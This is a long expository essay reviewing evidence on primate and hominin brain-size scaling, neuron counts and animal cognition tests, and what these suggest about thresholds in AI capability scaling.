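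The average predicted brain volume for a primate with the mass of *Homo sapiens* was 438 mL. The actual volume, 1,478 mL, is 238 percent greater. All nine hominins, including the earliest, were outliers, with brains at least 51 percent larger than predicted.

This contradicts a 2009 estimate by Azevedo, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues that the human brain is only about 10 percent heavier than expected for a primate of human weight. Miller and colleagues reject that figure because the earlier analysis ignored shared ancestry and included humans in the data used to draw the line. An extreme point at the edge of a graph pulls the line towards itself, making the point look less extreme.

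Both objections are sound, but the choice of comparison species also matters. The prediction of 438 mL depends heavily on the great apes, and Herculano-Houzel and Kaas have argued that great apes have unusually large bodies rather than unusually small brains. If so, 438 mL is too low a baseline. Even if the baseline were twice as high, the human braincase would still be about 70 percent larger than expected, so humans do depart from the primate pattern, although the exact size of the departure is uncertain.

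The figures for the early hominins are less certain. Miller and colleagues list *Paranthropus boisei* at 34 kg, from a single female specimen, while the Western Washington average for the species is 52 kg. At the higher weight, its excess would fall from 51 percent to less than 20 percent. This helps explain why the Western Washington researchers place it near the ordinary primate line, along with older hominins such as *Ardipithecus ramidus*, which had a 300 mL braincase 4.4 million years ago.

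Without the correction for body mass, humans were no longer outliers. Miller and colleagues attribute this to the wide range of primate braincase volumes, from 1.6 mL in mouse lemurs to 1,478 mL in humans. The test was lenient because the data used to predict the human value included Neanderthals. The finding still matters for the claim that more of the same scaling crosses thresholds, because that claim is about absolute brain size, not brain size relative to body size.

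Montgomery, Capellini and colleagues (2010), in *Reconstructing the ups and downs of primate brain evolution*, seem to have found the reverse. They estimated the brain and body sizes of extinct ancestors throughout the primate tree and measured the change along each branch. The branch leading to humans gained about 140 g of brain mass per million years, more than any other. Its brain mass grew nearly fourfold, from about 340 to 1,330 g, but this was only the seventh-largest proportional increase. When body mass and time are accounted for, brains grew faster on at least three other branches, including those leading to baboons and capuchins.

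The two results are compatible because the researchers measured different things. Miller and colleagues compared each species' brain size with the size predicted from its relatives, while Montgomery and colleagues compared how much and how fast brain size changed in each lineage. A brain that is already large gains many grams from a modest percentage increase. However, Venditti and colleagues, who studied far more species, found exceptionally fast change on the human branch, so it remains unsettled how unusual the pace was.

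Most of the brain's parts grew together. Miller and colleagues found that the human neocortex is about as large as the rest of the brain would predict, although researchers have long assumed that human evolution mainly enlarged this part. Its relative size had increased just once, near the origin of the group that contains monkeys, apes and tarsiers. The cerebellum, which helps control movement and contributes to thinking, became relatively larger when the apes appeared, long before hominins. At this coarse level the human brain looks like an enlarged ape brain, which fits the threshold claim better than the claim that evolution found a new kind of scaling.

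One line of fossil evidence suggests the opposite. Seymour and colleagues measured the width of the skull openings for the carotid arteries, which supply most of the brain, and used it to calculate blood flow. In living primates, flow rises almost in proportion to brain volume, with an exponent of 0.95, but in hominins the exponent was 1.41. Brain volume increased 3.5-fold from the smallest to the largest hominin species while blood flow increased sixfold, so each millilitre of brain received about 1.7 times as much blood. The researchers suggest that the neurons had more connections or were more active.

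If this result is right, hominin brain tissue became more metabolically active, a change that brain mass alone cannot show. But half of the study's 12 species are represented by only one skull, and the confidence interval for the exponent barely excludes 1. The formula for blood flow also relies on measurements in living humans and rats.

### Two small members of the genus

Two recently discovered species do not fit a pattern of steady growth. *Homo floresiensis*, nicknamed the hobbit, lived on the Indonesian island of Flores until about 60,000 years ago and had a braincase of 417 mL, about the size of a chimpanzee's. *Homo naledi* lived in southern Africa around 270,000 years ago and had a braincase of 545 mL. Other hominins alive at the same time as each species had brains more than twice as large.

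The Western Washington researchers conclude that both species have brains of the size expected from the *Homo* line, given their small bodies. The match is close for *Homo floresiensis*, but it is partly circular because this species, the smallest of only seven, strongly influences the line. Without the two small species, the other five give a slope of about 1.04. On that line, the brain of *Homo floresiensis* is about a fifth smaller than expected, and that of *Homo naledi* is more than a quarter smaller. With so few species, neither shortfall is large enough to rule out a shared line.

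*Homo floresiensis* could still offer a rare test of whether the steep slope also holds when bodies shrink. One hypothesis is that it descended from *Homo erectus* and shrank on its island. Going from the average *Homo erectus* to *Homo floresiensis* in the Western Washington data gives an exponent of 1.13, so the brain would have shrunk proportionally slightly more than the body. A steep hominin scaling rule would predict this, but other primates show a shallower slope. Montgomery and colleagues identified ten branches of the primate tree on which both brain and body shrank, and the exponents averaged 0.27, with a maximum of 0.83.

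However, the test's result depends on the assumed ancestor and body mass. *Homo floresiensis* may instead have descended from *Homo habilis* or from the small-brained hominins found at Dmanisi in Georgia. Estimates of its body mass in the 2010 analysis range from 16 to 32 kg. With a Dmanisi ancestor and a body mass of 24 kg, Montgomery and colleagues found an exponent of 0.68, well within the ordinary range. Nobody can tell from the present fossils whether this lineage followed a scaling pattern specific to hominins or shrank as other primates do.

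The species is also hard to reconcile with a simple threshold in brain size. Archaeologists have found stone tools and signs of butchery with its remains, and possibly signs of fire. These skills evidently did not require a brain several hundred millilitres larger, though if its ancestors had larger brains, the species might have kept abilities that a lineage with consistently small brains would not have developed.

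### A jump, a bend or a steady climb

The chart does not show change over time, so it cannot show whether brains grew suddenly. Miller and colleagues calculated how far each hominin's brain exceeded its predicted size, then compared four models of how that excess had changed since the split from chimpanzees: random drift, a steady trend, acceleration without a trend, and an accelerating trend. They scored the models with AICc, which balances fit against the number of parameters; lower scores are better. The accelerating trend scored best at −23.4, followed by acceleration without a trend at −21.9, the steady trend at −17.6, and drift at −14.6. The evidence for acceleration is fairly good for such a small sample, but the accelerating trend's lead of 1.5 over acceleration without a trend is slight.

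They also looked for places in the family tree where the relation between brain and body size had shifted, using two models. In one, brain size drifts and the underlying relation stays the same throughout. In the other, selection pulls brain size towards a target line, which can move on particular branches. The drift model was clearly better with one published hominin tree, and the shifting model was clearly better with another. With that second tree, the shifting model placed changes at the origin of hominins and on the lineage leading to humans and Neanderthals, although two of its parameters had not settled on stable values.

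In every version of the shifting model, brains became larger relative to body size along the human lineage. But the distinct steps in scaling, which come closest to the "hominid inflection", appeared with one reasonable evolutionary tree and not with another. The model also changes the height and slope of the scaling line together, so a shift does not prove that the exponent changed.

Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) used much more data in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, with 285 crania spanning about seven million years. They separated change within each species from differences between species. Gould and the palaeontologist Niles Eldredge had argued that brains grew mainly in bursts when new species formed, with little change in between. *Through Time and Across Traits* (2026) summarizes their view as larger-brained species outlasting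 the others while each species stayed much the same. If this view were correct, later species would have larger brains but individual species would show no trend.

Püschel and colleagues found the opposite pattern. Brains grew over time within species. After accounting for this growth and for body mass, they found no further trend from one species to the next. Descendant species kept the gains of their ancestors and added their own. The number of times a lineage had split didn't predict its brain size either. Brains grew faster within later species. Growth was slow in *Australopithecus africanus* and fastest in Neanderthals.

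To account for uncertainty, the team repeated the analysis on 1,000 versions of the data and 1,000 family trees, varying the dates, the body masses and the assignment of disputed fossils to species. They also tested whether *Homo naledi* and *Homo floresiensis* changed the outcome and found that they did not.

Of the 285 specimens, 184 had no body mass, so the researchers drew a value at random from the range for the species. For species with many fossils, they matched the draws by age and region. Random values can't track brain size within a species, so the finding that body mass had no effect within species is partly a product of the method. However, large samples of living people and monkeys also show only a weak link between body mass and brain size, and another way of filling the gaps gave the same result. The fossil record also averages only about one skull per 25,000 years, unevenly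 spread, so a burst of growth shorter than that could easily go unnoticed.

Dunbar describes a more dramatic change. He compared each fossil hominin with living chimpanzees, calculated how far its brain exceeded the size expected for its body mass, and plotted the excess against time. The australopithecines lie on the same trend as many other primates. He sees a "phase shift", a steep upturn in relative brain size, with the appearance of *Homo* about 2.5 million years ago.

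Dunbar's own statistics suggest a change of trend that falls well short of a phase change. A curve through all the points accounts for 72 percent of the variation, while a straight line accounts for 98 percent once he leaves out the two oldest australopithecines. These percentages come from different sets of points, so they don't show that the line is the better model, and a slow start followed by steady growth would produce the same result. But a straight line over roughly the last three million years leaves little room for a jump.

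Relative brain size can mislead because it also depends on body size. It rises from fossil to modern *Homo sapiens*, and Dunbar attributes this to modern people having smaller bodies.

Other researchers date the bend differently. According to *Correlates of Vocal Tract Evolution in Late Pliocene and Pleistocene Hominins*, DeSilva and colleagues estimated a change at 2.10 million years ago, give or take 70,000 years. The Western Washington researchers discuss a biological shift around 3 million years ago, perhaps in fetal growth. *Evolving a Field* (2026) reports that Gingerich found two periods of increase within the last two million years.

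Researchers disagree partly because only some of them correct for body size. The average volumes and dates in the Western Washington data imply that brain size doubled every 3.4 million years between *Australopithecus afarensis* and *Homo habilis*, every 1.3 million years from there to *Homo erectus*, and every 1.5 million years from there to *Homo sapiens*. Absolute brain size therefore began growing faster around two million years ago, and its doubling time then stayed roughly constant.

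Over the same three intervals, the ratio of actual brain volume to the volume expected for a primate, from the table above, grew by roughly 17, 13 and 58 percent per million years. This ratio accelerated late because the body grew along with the brain up to *Homo erectus* but hardly at all afterwards. These are crude averages, especially for *Homo erectus*, which existed for well over a million years, but they show how the same fossils can yield an early or a late acceleration, depending on the measure.

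It isn't even clear that brain growth should be corrected for body growth. Grabowski (2018) argues that selection for larger brains alone may have enlarged both brain and body in the transition to *Homo erectus*. The usual correction attributes part of the brain's growth to body growth, but if Grabowski is right, that body growth was itself a result of selection for larger brains.

### Larger brains and later inventions

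The record does not show new technology following brain growth fairly closely, as it should if brain size set the limits of what hominins could do. The volumes in the next table come mostly from the Western Washington data, and the dates are the usual approximate ones.

| Years ago | Earliest clear evidence of | Endocranial volume at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 million | Stone tools | About 460 mL (*Australopithecus afarensis*) |
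| 1.8 million | Handaxes | About 610 mL (*Homo habilis*), more in early *Homo erectus* |
| 100,000 or somewhat more | Beads and engraved pigment | About 1,470 mL (fossil *Homo sapiens*) |
| 11,500 | Farming | 1,350 to 1,470 mL |
| 250 | Steam-powered industry | About 1,350 mL |

Hominins first made stone tools when their brains were still close to the size of an ape's. The Dmanisi hominins had reached the Caucasus with braincases of about 550 to 775 mL. After that, brains grew much larger while technology changed little. Hominins made handaxes for more than a million years, during which the typical braincase grew from well under 1,000 mL to more than 1,200 mL.

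The *Homo heidelbergensis* fossils in the Western Washington data have an average date of about 290,000 years ago and an average braincase volume of 1,282 mL, 87 percent of the later *Homo sapiens* figure. Farming began after 96 percent of the time between then and now had passed, and industry began after 99.9 percent.

Brains were not growing when farming and industry arrived, and they may have been shrinking. Henneberg (1998) calculated that human brain size has fallen by about 10 percent in the past 30,000 years, along with body size. Data cited in *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (2025) place the decline within the last 10,000 years. The steepest rise in human power therefore needed no increase in brain size. Henneberg went further and concluded that the gross anatomy of the brain has no bearing on its abilities, but a modest decline in people with smaller bodies is weak evidence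 about the difference between a 450 mL brain and a 1,400 mL one.

Tools and ornaments are an imperfect record of ability. Wood, language and songs leave little trace, and people who could have farmed may have had no reason to while the climate was harsh and populations were sparse. So although achievements came long after brain growth, the ability to achieve them may have come earlier. *Evolutionary drivers of encephalization and facial reduction in the genus Homo* (2026) acknowledges that researchers generally assume that selection for cognition drove the changes in behaviour and that cognition rose with relative brain size.

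A defender of thresholds can plausibly reply that a large brain was necessary but not sufficient, and that knowledge had to accumulate before its effects became visible. In that case, the sudden part of human history depends on the accumulation of knowledge, and the growth of the brain can't be evidence for how abruptly powerful AI would arrive.

### What "inflection" can mean

The evidence for a distinct hominid slope in brain size against body mass is weak. Published slopes range from 0.76 to 1.27, depending on which species and body weights are used, and species of equal body mass have very different brain sizes. Sutskever's phrase about a different scaling exponent gives the impression of a rule that would hold for any new hominin added to the chart.

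There is good evidence that hominin brains departed from the primate pattern. They became much larger than those of other primates would predict, and the gap widened over millions of years.

The word could also refer to a bend in the curve of brain size against time. Growth probably sped up, most likely between three and two million years ago and perhaps again later. Even at the fastest of the rates above, brain size took 1.3 million years, or more than 50,000 generations, to double. That is a rise of about 5 percent every hundred thousand years.

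## Neuron counts and tests of animal ability

Brain weight is a poor guide to ability if a gram of brain holds many more neurons in one animal than in another. Neuron counts test the claim that adding more of the same parts crosses thresholds more directly than skull size or brain weight does, because the claim is about the number of parts. For a long time, few counts were available. Textbooks put the number of neurons in the human brain at 100 billion, but when Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent surveyed senior neuroscientists in 2007, none could cite an original source for the figure.

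### Counting cells in dissolved brains

Herculano-Houzel and Lent had already published a new way to count neurons, the isotropic fractionator. Researchers had usually measured the density of neurons in small samples of tissue and multiplied it by the volume of the brain region, which gives a wrong answer if the samples are denser or sparser than the rest. The isotropic fractionator avoids this problem by turning the tissue into a uniform liquid. *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* describes the steps. Researchers dissolve a brain region in detergent, collect the cell nuclei, and shake the liquid until the nuclei spread evenly. They count the nuclei in small samples under a microscope to estimate the total. Then they apply a marker for NeuN, a protein in the nuclei of most neurons, to find what fraction of the nuclei came from neurons. Each neuron has one nucleus, so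 multiplying that fraction by the total number of nuclei gives the number of neurons.

*The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) compared how brain mass increases with the number of neurons, N, in rodents and primates. Brain mass rises as N^1.55 in rodents and as N^1.056 in primates, so a rodent brain with ten times as many neurons is about 35 times heavier, while a primate brain with ten times as many is only about 11 times heavier. As the number of neurons increases, the neurons, including their branches, get larger in rodents but stay about the same size in primates.

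This explains how a smaller brain can have more neurons than a larger one. The capybara, a giant rodent, has a 75 g brain with 1.6 billion neurons. A capuchin monkey's brain weighs 52 g but has 3.7 billion, and its cerebral cortex has about four times as many neurons as the capybara's. The difference between rodents and primates grows with brain size, as the next table shows for brains of human weight. The rodent and primate columns give predictions from the scaling rules, and the human column gives measured averages.

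| | Rodent brain of 1.5 kg | Primate brain of 1.5 kg | Human brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the whole brain | 12 billion | 93 billion | 86 billion |
| Neurons in the cerebral cortex | 2 billion | 25 billion | 16 billion |
| Neurons in the cerebellum | 10 billion | 61 billion | 69 billion |

Humans have 92 percent of the neurons predicted for a primate, and Herculano-Houzel concluded that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain. On this account, humans have an advantage because primate brains pack neurons densely and the human brain is the largest of them. A rodent would need a brain of about 35 kg to hold 86 billion neurons.

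The human cortex fits the rule less well than the brain's total neuron count does. It has 16 billion neurons where the rule predicts 25 billion, a shortfall of 36 percent, which Herculano-Houzel describes as slightly below expectation. The shortfall matters because she later came to see the cortex as the most important part of the brain for cognition. It doesn't suggest that the human cortex is specially enriched in neurons. Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region* (2016) covers a study that looked for such enrichment in the prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead that many researchers associate with planning, and found that its share of neurons had not expanded in human evolution.

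The usual figure of 86 billion neurons for the human brain comes from only four brains, all from men. Goriely (2024) calculated in *Eighty-six billion and counting* that, with so few brains, the true average for such men could be anywhere from 73 to 99 billion. A second laboratory used the same technique on five elderly women and found an average of 67 billion, with a range for the true average of 61 to 73 billion. The two ranges meet only at 73 billion, and differences in brain weight explain only part of the gap. The figures for our closest relatives are even less certain. The 28 billion neurons usually given for chimpanzees and 33 billion for gorillas are predictions from the primate rule, not counts of whole brains. Humans therefore have between two and three times as many neurons as a gorilla. This estimate is precise enough to support the idea that the human brain is a scaled-up primate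 brain, but not to locate a threshold.

### From neurons to networks

Carl Shulman, who studies the long-run effects of advanced AI, drew a lesson for AI from these counts in a June 2023 interview with Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Patel asked whether the gap between octopuses and humans was evidence of a hard step that rarely happens in evolution. Shulman answered that brute force could explain much of how humans differ from other animals. Humans have brains about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and a longer childhood in which to learn. In AI terms, they are a bigger model with more training time, and developers keep seeing large, consistent gains when they increase both.

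He also explained why other animals had not done the same. For an animal that is likely to be eaten, the chance of surviving childhood falls exponentially as childhood gets longer. If a small mammal has a 50 percent chance of dying every three months, only one in 1,024 survives for 30 months, so hardly any would live to use what they had learned. An AI developer who trains a model for ten times as long pays only about ten times as much. Shulman inferred that animals are badly undertrained for the size of their brains. He based this on the Chinchilla result, a finding by DeepMind researchers about how much text a model of a given size should train on. As a rough illustration, the Chinchilla rule of thumb is about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each parameter. If each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, counts as one parameter, the ideal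 training run is 2,000 trillion tokens, which would take more than 60 million years at one token per second.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen had made a similar argument in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay written after OpenAI announced GPT-3. He argued that once developers have a design that works at any size, as brain tissue seems to, they can keep training larger networks. In his view, more sophisticated behaviour will appear because it is the easiest way for a network to do well on everything in its training data. Powerful networks would then be scaled-up weak ones, much as human brains look like scaled-up primate brains.

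Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has described a ladder from insects to humans in which each step is a tenfold increase in scale. Developers can use it to estimate roughly which animal a network of a given size should resemble. Neuron counts broadly fit the ladder, since a honeybee has about a million neurons and a person about 86 billion, a difference of about five steps. But a chimpanzee has a predicted 28 billion, about a third of the human count, which puts it only half a step below humans. If size alone produced language and science, most of what people care about appeared within that half step, and the four and a half steps before it brought much less visible change. Someone who accepts this ladder should therefore expect either a threshold near the top or a second cause, such as cumulative culture.

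A mismatch in units weakens the analogy. AI researchers measure a network's size by its parameters, most of which are the strengths of connections, so the closest biological counterpart of a parameter is the synapse, not the neuron. Herculano-Houzel's chapter in *In the Light of Evolution* cites scattered evidence that the density of synapses is about the same in all species, in which case the number of synapses is proportional to brain size. A cow and a chimpanzee, whose brains both weigh about 400 g, would then have similar numbers of synapses, and synapse counts could not explain why the chimpanzee is so much more capable. If her reading is right, the biological evidence favours counting neurons over counting synapses, even though synapses are more like parameters. Shulman's argument could still hold, since he also relies on what has happened when developers enlarged their models, but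 the neuron counts would give it less independent support than they seem to.

### Elephants, whales and clever birds

In the same chapter, Herculano-Houzel predicted that humans had more neurons than any other animal. She had no counts for elephants or whales, but the low density of neurons in samples of their cortex suggested that they followed something close to the rodent rule. In 2014 her own team disproved the prediction by dissolving the brain of an African elephant and counting its neurons. *The elephant brain in numbers* reports 257 billion, three times the human number.

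However, 251 billion of the elephant's neurons were in the cerebellum, which the team thought might reflect some specialization in sensing and movement. The rest of the brain, including a cortex much larger than ours, had only about 6 billion, compared with 16 billion in the human cortex alone. Neither scaling rule had predicted this. For an elephant brain of that size, the rodent rule predicted 23 billion neurons in total, with 3 billion in the cortex, while the primate rule predicted 241 billion, with 62 billion in the cortex.

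By 2016, in *The human advantage*, Herculano-Houzel attributed humans' cognitive advantage to the number of neurons in the cerebral cortex rather than in the whole brain. The cortex's role in complex processing is a good reason to single it out. But the whole-brain count had already failed to rank humans first, because elephants have more neurons in total. As with the encephalization quotient, ranking humans first is weak evidence for a measure.

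Pilot whales are a harder case for the revised claim. In 2014, researchers who sampled the cortex of long-finned pilot whales estimated that it contained about 37 billion neurons, more than twice the human figure. If they were right, reaching a threshold number of cortical neurons could not be sufficient for human abilities. But they extrapolated from samples, a method that has produced large errors before. A 2005 estimate gave the African elephant 11 billion cortical neurons, almost twice as many as were later found in its whole brain outside the cerebellum. In *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, Caspar, Gutiérrez‐Ibáñez and colleagues (2025) withdrew their earlier argument that relied on the high whale numbers, because a new count of a minke whale's brain suggested that previous studies may have greatly overestimated them. The question is still open because the new count was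 for a different species, but whales are no longer a clear counterexample.

Studies of crows and parrots support the idea that the number of neurons matters more to an animal's ability than brain weight. Olkowicz and colleagues counted neurons in 28 bird species in 2016. A raven's brain weighs about 14 g and has about 1.2 billion neurons in the pallium, the part of a bird's forebrain that corresponds most closely to the mammalian cortex. A capuchin has 1.1 billion cortical neurons in a brain almost four times as heavy. A blue-and-yellow macaw has about 1.9 billion neurons in the pallium, slightly more than a rhesus monkey has in its cortex. Bird and mammal brains look very different inside, and their lineages separated more than 300 million years ago. Both groups nevertheless produced clever animals with a billion or more forebrain neurons, which suggests that ability does not depend on one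 particular layout and is encouraging for AI developers, whose networks resemble neither kind of brain.

Caspar and colleagues think this reasoning goes too far. They calculated that body mass accounts for about 80 percent of the variation in forebrain neuron numbers across mammals, about 90 percent across primates, and 88 percent across parrots and songbirds. Ravens and humans both have roughly the number expected for their body mass within their own groups. If neuron numbers track body mass this closely, at least some of the neurons probably handle the demands of a larger body. They also point out that some small-brained fish perform about as well on certain tests as mammals and birds with far more neurons. They consider the correlation between neuron counts and ability too noisy to predict what a given species can do, and they find it implausible that adding unspecified neurons is enough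 to produce new abilities.

Their human result appears to conflict with the large excess that Miller and colleagues found, probably because the two groups used different species and methods.

Marhounová, Kotrschal and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes*, came closer to testing cause and effect by counting neurons in guppies bred for large or small brains. The two groups differed by more than 15 percent in relative brain mass, and their neuron counts differed correspondingly. The larger-brained guppies had done better in earlier cognitive tests, though selection could have changed other traits as well. Caspar and colleagues note that researchers looked for a link between neuron number and performance in laboratory mice and did not find one.

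### What the animals could do

Comparing abilities across species is difficult because a test can favour animals with hands, good eyesight or experience of people. To deal with this, Deaner and colleagues in 2007 used an earlier meta-analysis that had combined published results for 24 genera of non-human primates in nine kinds of laboratory problem, such as choosing which of several crossed strings has food at the end, or learning that a previously wrong choice is now the right one. A statistical model had given each genus a single score for general ability. Deaner and colleagues found that absolute brain size predicted these scores best, and that measures corrected for body size predicted them poorly. Measures of the neocortex alone did no better than the size of the whole brain.

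In a 2014 study, MacLean and colleagues instead ran new tests on 567 animals from 36 species. They measured self-control, which Edge's *ABSOLUTE BRAIN SIZE MATTERS* explains as the ability to refrain from doing something counterproductive. In one test, an animal learned to take food from the open end of an opaque tube. The experimenters then replaced the tube with a transparent one, and the animal had to go round to the end again rather than bump into the wall in front of the visible food. In the other test, an animal repeatedly found food under one container, then watched a person move the food to another container, and passed if it searched there. Absolute brain volume again predicted the scores better than brain volume corrected for body mass. Among primates, species with a more varied diet also did better, but species that lived in larger groups did not.

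Both results fit the view that size matters, but later work on crows complicates the second. Jelbert and colleagues suspected that many non-primates failed the container test because they had trouble following a human hand. They trained New Caledonian crows to track food that a person moved, and these birds were then more likely to pass than birds that had practised an unrelated task. Kabadayi and colleagues gave the tube test to ravens, jackdaws and New Caledonian crows, which succeeded in 100, 97 and 92 percent of trials. The ravens matched chimpanzees, whose brains are almost thirty times as heavy. Neuron numbers don't fully explain this either. Chimpanzees have an estimated 6 to 7 billion cortical neurons, according to *No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons* (2016), while ravens have 1.2 billion neurons in the pallium. Both species score close to 100 percent, so the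 test is too easy to tell them apart.

In 2007, Herrmann and colleagues gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The physical tasks involved space, quantity and causality, such as tracking a hidden reward or choosing the right tool. The social tasks included following another's gaze and learning a solution by watching someone else.

| | Physical tasks, correct | Social tasks, correct |
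|---|---|---|
| Children aged two and a half | 68% | 74% |
| Chimpanzees | 68% | 36% |
| Orangutans | 59% | 33% |

The equal scores on physical tasks are hard to reconcile with a simple version of the threshold claim. By age two and a half, a child's brain has reached about 80 percent of its adult volume, so the children had brains well over twice the size of the chimpanzees' but did no better on those tasks. Shulman's comparison offers a possible explanation. Most of the apes were several years older, so the children were like large models early in training. On this view, their advantage in social learning lets them pull ahead later, and a larger brain improves ability only in combination with years of teaching.

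The social gap may also be smaller than it looks. Frans de Waal and colleagues objected that the children dealt with an experimenter of their own species and had a parent close by, while the apes dealt with a human. This could have lowered the apes' social scores more than their physical scores.

None of the three studies shows a threshold. Deaner and MacLean and their colleagues found gradients, in which average scores rose with brain size across many species, and neither group included people. Herrmann and colleagues found a large difference in one kind of task, but they compared brains of only two size classes, and a gap between two points looks the same whether ability rises steadily between them or jumps. No living primate can fill the gap. Great ape brains weigh up to about 500 g and human brains about 1,350 g, and every species in between is extinct. (AI researchers can train models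 at any size they like, which is why the dispute over emergent abilities in language models is easier to settle.)

### How more of the same could become something new

A gradient in test scores is compatible with a threshold in some underlying capacity, and several researchers have tried to explain how such a threshold could arise. Herculano-Houzel expected ability to rise exponentially with the number of neurons, because neurons work in combination, and thought there might be a threshold once information processing reached critical points. On this view, the step from gorillas to humans might bring a much larger gain in ability than the step from baboons to gorillas, although the number of neurons roughly triples in each.

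Her own data on wiring are a reason to doubt this. The number of possible combinations grows very quickly, but each neuron connects to only a tiny fraction of the others. In the primate cortex, the number of neurons that send fibres into the white matter, the brain's long-distance cabling, rises as N^0.841, where N is the total number of cortical neurons. A cortex with ten times as many neurons therefore has only about seven times as many with these long-range connections, so larger brains work more locally. Exponential gains are still possible, but showing them would require measurements of ability.

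Richard Granger, a neuroscientist at Dartmouth College, has proposed a much more specific mechanism. *The grammar of mammalian brain capacity* (Rodriguez and Granger, 2016) starts from the observation that the size of a mammal's whole brain predicts the size of almost every part. The parts grow at different fixed rates, and the neocortex grows fastest, so its proportion to older structures rises predictably in larger brains. Rodriguez and Granger conclude that human abilities mostly did not come from newly evolved circuits. They therefore looked for a kind of computation in which adding more of the same parts produces something qualitatively new, and found it in the theory of formal grammars.

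A formal grammar is a set of rules for building sequences, and mathematicians classify grammars by the memory a machine needs to recognize the sequences they produce. A finite-state machine has a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. It can't always tell whether a sequence is some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as ab, aabb or aaabbb, because with enough a's it runs out of states for keeping count. A machine that also has a stack, a memory that works like a pile of plates, can do this. It adds a plate for each a and removes one for each b, and the numbers match if the last b removes the last plate. Machines of this kind can recognize the sequences produced by context-free grammars.

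A machine with a single stack can't recognize sequences with equal numbers of a's, b's and c's. After it has removed a plate for each b, nothing is left to check the c's against. Machines with stacks nested inside other stacks can do this, and they recognize a larger class of languages, those generated by indexed grammars. So a modest addition of the same component lets the machine do something it could not do before, however long it ran.

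To connect this to the brain, Rodriguez and Granger simulated loops between the cortex and the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. The loops grouped inputs into categories and linked categories into sequences. Repeating these operations from one cortical area to the next builds up the rules of a grammar. The hippocampus, a structure important for memory and navigation, replays recent sequences of activity forwards and backwards, as it might if it were adding items to a stack and removing them. Rodriguez and Granger conjecture that a brain with more cortex relative to its hippocampus can nest its stacks, holding one result in the cortex while it calls up another. On this hypothesis, human brains have reached the indexed grammars. *Toward the quantification of cognition* (Granger, 2020) adds that other animals reach context-free grammars at most, and that human syntax requires nested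 stacks.

This is the clearest available account of how an increase in quantity could produce a new kind of ability, but it depends on links that haven't been tested. Nobody has shown that the hippocampus works as a stack or measured the ratio at which nesting would begin. Large whales and elephants are again a problem, because if the ratio rises with brain size in all mammals, theirs should be high enough for nested stacks. Rodriguez and Granger acknowledge that groups such as rodents and primates follow distinct variants of the rule, which might help solve this problem, and that human-specific cells or circuits could still be found.

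Another objection, a mathematical one, is that the classes differ sharply only if the stack can grow without limit. Real brains have limited memory, and people lose track of sentences with several nested clauses. A finite-state machine with enough states can handle every sequence up to any fixed length. In practice, then, the length and depth of the patterns an animal can follow may increase gradually, without a sharp boundary. AI developers would learn little about size from the boundary in any case, because even a very small program can have a stack.

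Jessica Cantlon and Steven Piantadosi proposed a more general account in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (2024). They argue that humans differ from other animals in the overall amount of information they can process and share among systems such as memory, attention and learning, and that no special module for language, number or social understanding is needed to explain the difference. This quantitative increase can produce qualitatively new abilities because some rules and abstractions take a minimum amount of memory to represent. For example, an animal that can hold only two items in mind can learn that A is bigger than B, but it would need to hold four to draw analogies that compare the A–B relation with the C–D relation.

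Unlike Granger's theory, this one predicts many small thresholds, one for each rule with a different memory requirement, so overall ability could rise quite smoothly while particular skills appeared abruptly. It also explains why children acquire skills in a rough order as their capacity grows. Cantlon and Piantadosi argue that the experiments cited as evidence for special human modules are confounded, because the tasks people excel at often also demand more processing.

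The results from Herrmann and colleagues test this claim, since a general increase in capacity should help with physical problems as well as social ones. The toddlers' equal scores on the physical problems fit the theory only if their capacity was still immature or if the social tasks were more demanding. Memory tests have not given a simple ranking either. In 2007 Inoue and Matsuzawa reported that Ayumu, a young chimpanzee, recalled the positions of briefly flashed numerals better than university students did, although people who practised the task later matched him. Such exceptions don't refute the theory, but they show that its proponents need to measure capacity independently of the abilities they want it to explain.

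For AI, the difference between the two accounts matters more than their shared conclusion. If Granger is right, the important variable is the kind of memory a system has, which researchers could change through design. If Cantlon and Piantadosi are right, the important variable is general capacity, and making models larger is a reasonable way to increase it.

### Differences between people

Even if brain size drives ability across species, the two are only weakly related among people. Pietschnig and colleagues combined 88 studies in 2015 and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and intelligence test scores, and Nave and colleagues found 0.19 in a 2019 study of more than 13,000 British adults. Brain volume therefore accounts for only about 4 to 6 percent of the variation in scores.

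Brain volume may be a poor measure of neuron number within one species. In the five women's brains that Goriely examined, the second lightest had the most neurons and the second heaviest had the fewest. *The uniqueness of the human brain* compares three studies in which cortical neuron counts varied by 100 percent or more from person to person, ranging from 10 to 25 billion in one of them. Few people have had their neurons counted, so these studies can't show how far the numbers affect ability. Herculano-Houzel warned in 2009 against applying her rules to individuals. People's brains differ far less in size than those of different species, and the differences may have other causes, such as the number and pattern of connections or what a person has learned.

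*Making or breaking a thinking machine* (Grace, 2015) rejects the argument that AI will pass through the range of human intelligence very quickly and become superhuman soon after it first seems nearly human. Some writers have argued this because the brains of the least and most able people have almost the same size and design, which they take to mean that the human range must be narrow on any absolute scale. Katja Grace, who founded the research project AI Impacts, replies that the most able people may have better copies of the same brain design rather than a better design.

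She imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, some of which barely move. A slow rocket car with a broken fuel tank can be fixed in an afternoon, because it already contains nearly all the design work of a fast one. An engineer whose own first car is almost as fast as the slowest of them has done none of that work and could take two centuries to catch up, though the cars' similar appearance might lead the engineer to expect to match the rest soon. Similarly, a person with a severe cognitive impairment has a brain that took evolution hundreds of millions of years to produce, and an AI system with the same test score may be far from the next step.

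Grace also offers an evolutionary explanation for the spread. Harmful mutations arise in every generation, and selection removes them only gradually. If these mutations cause much of the variation in intelligence, the width of the human range depends on the balance between mutation and selection. The range would be about as wide whether better minds were easy or hard to design, so its width would not indicate how fast AI developers will progress.

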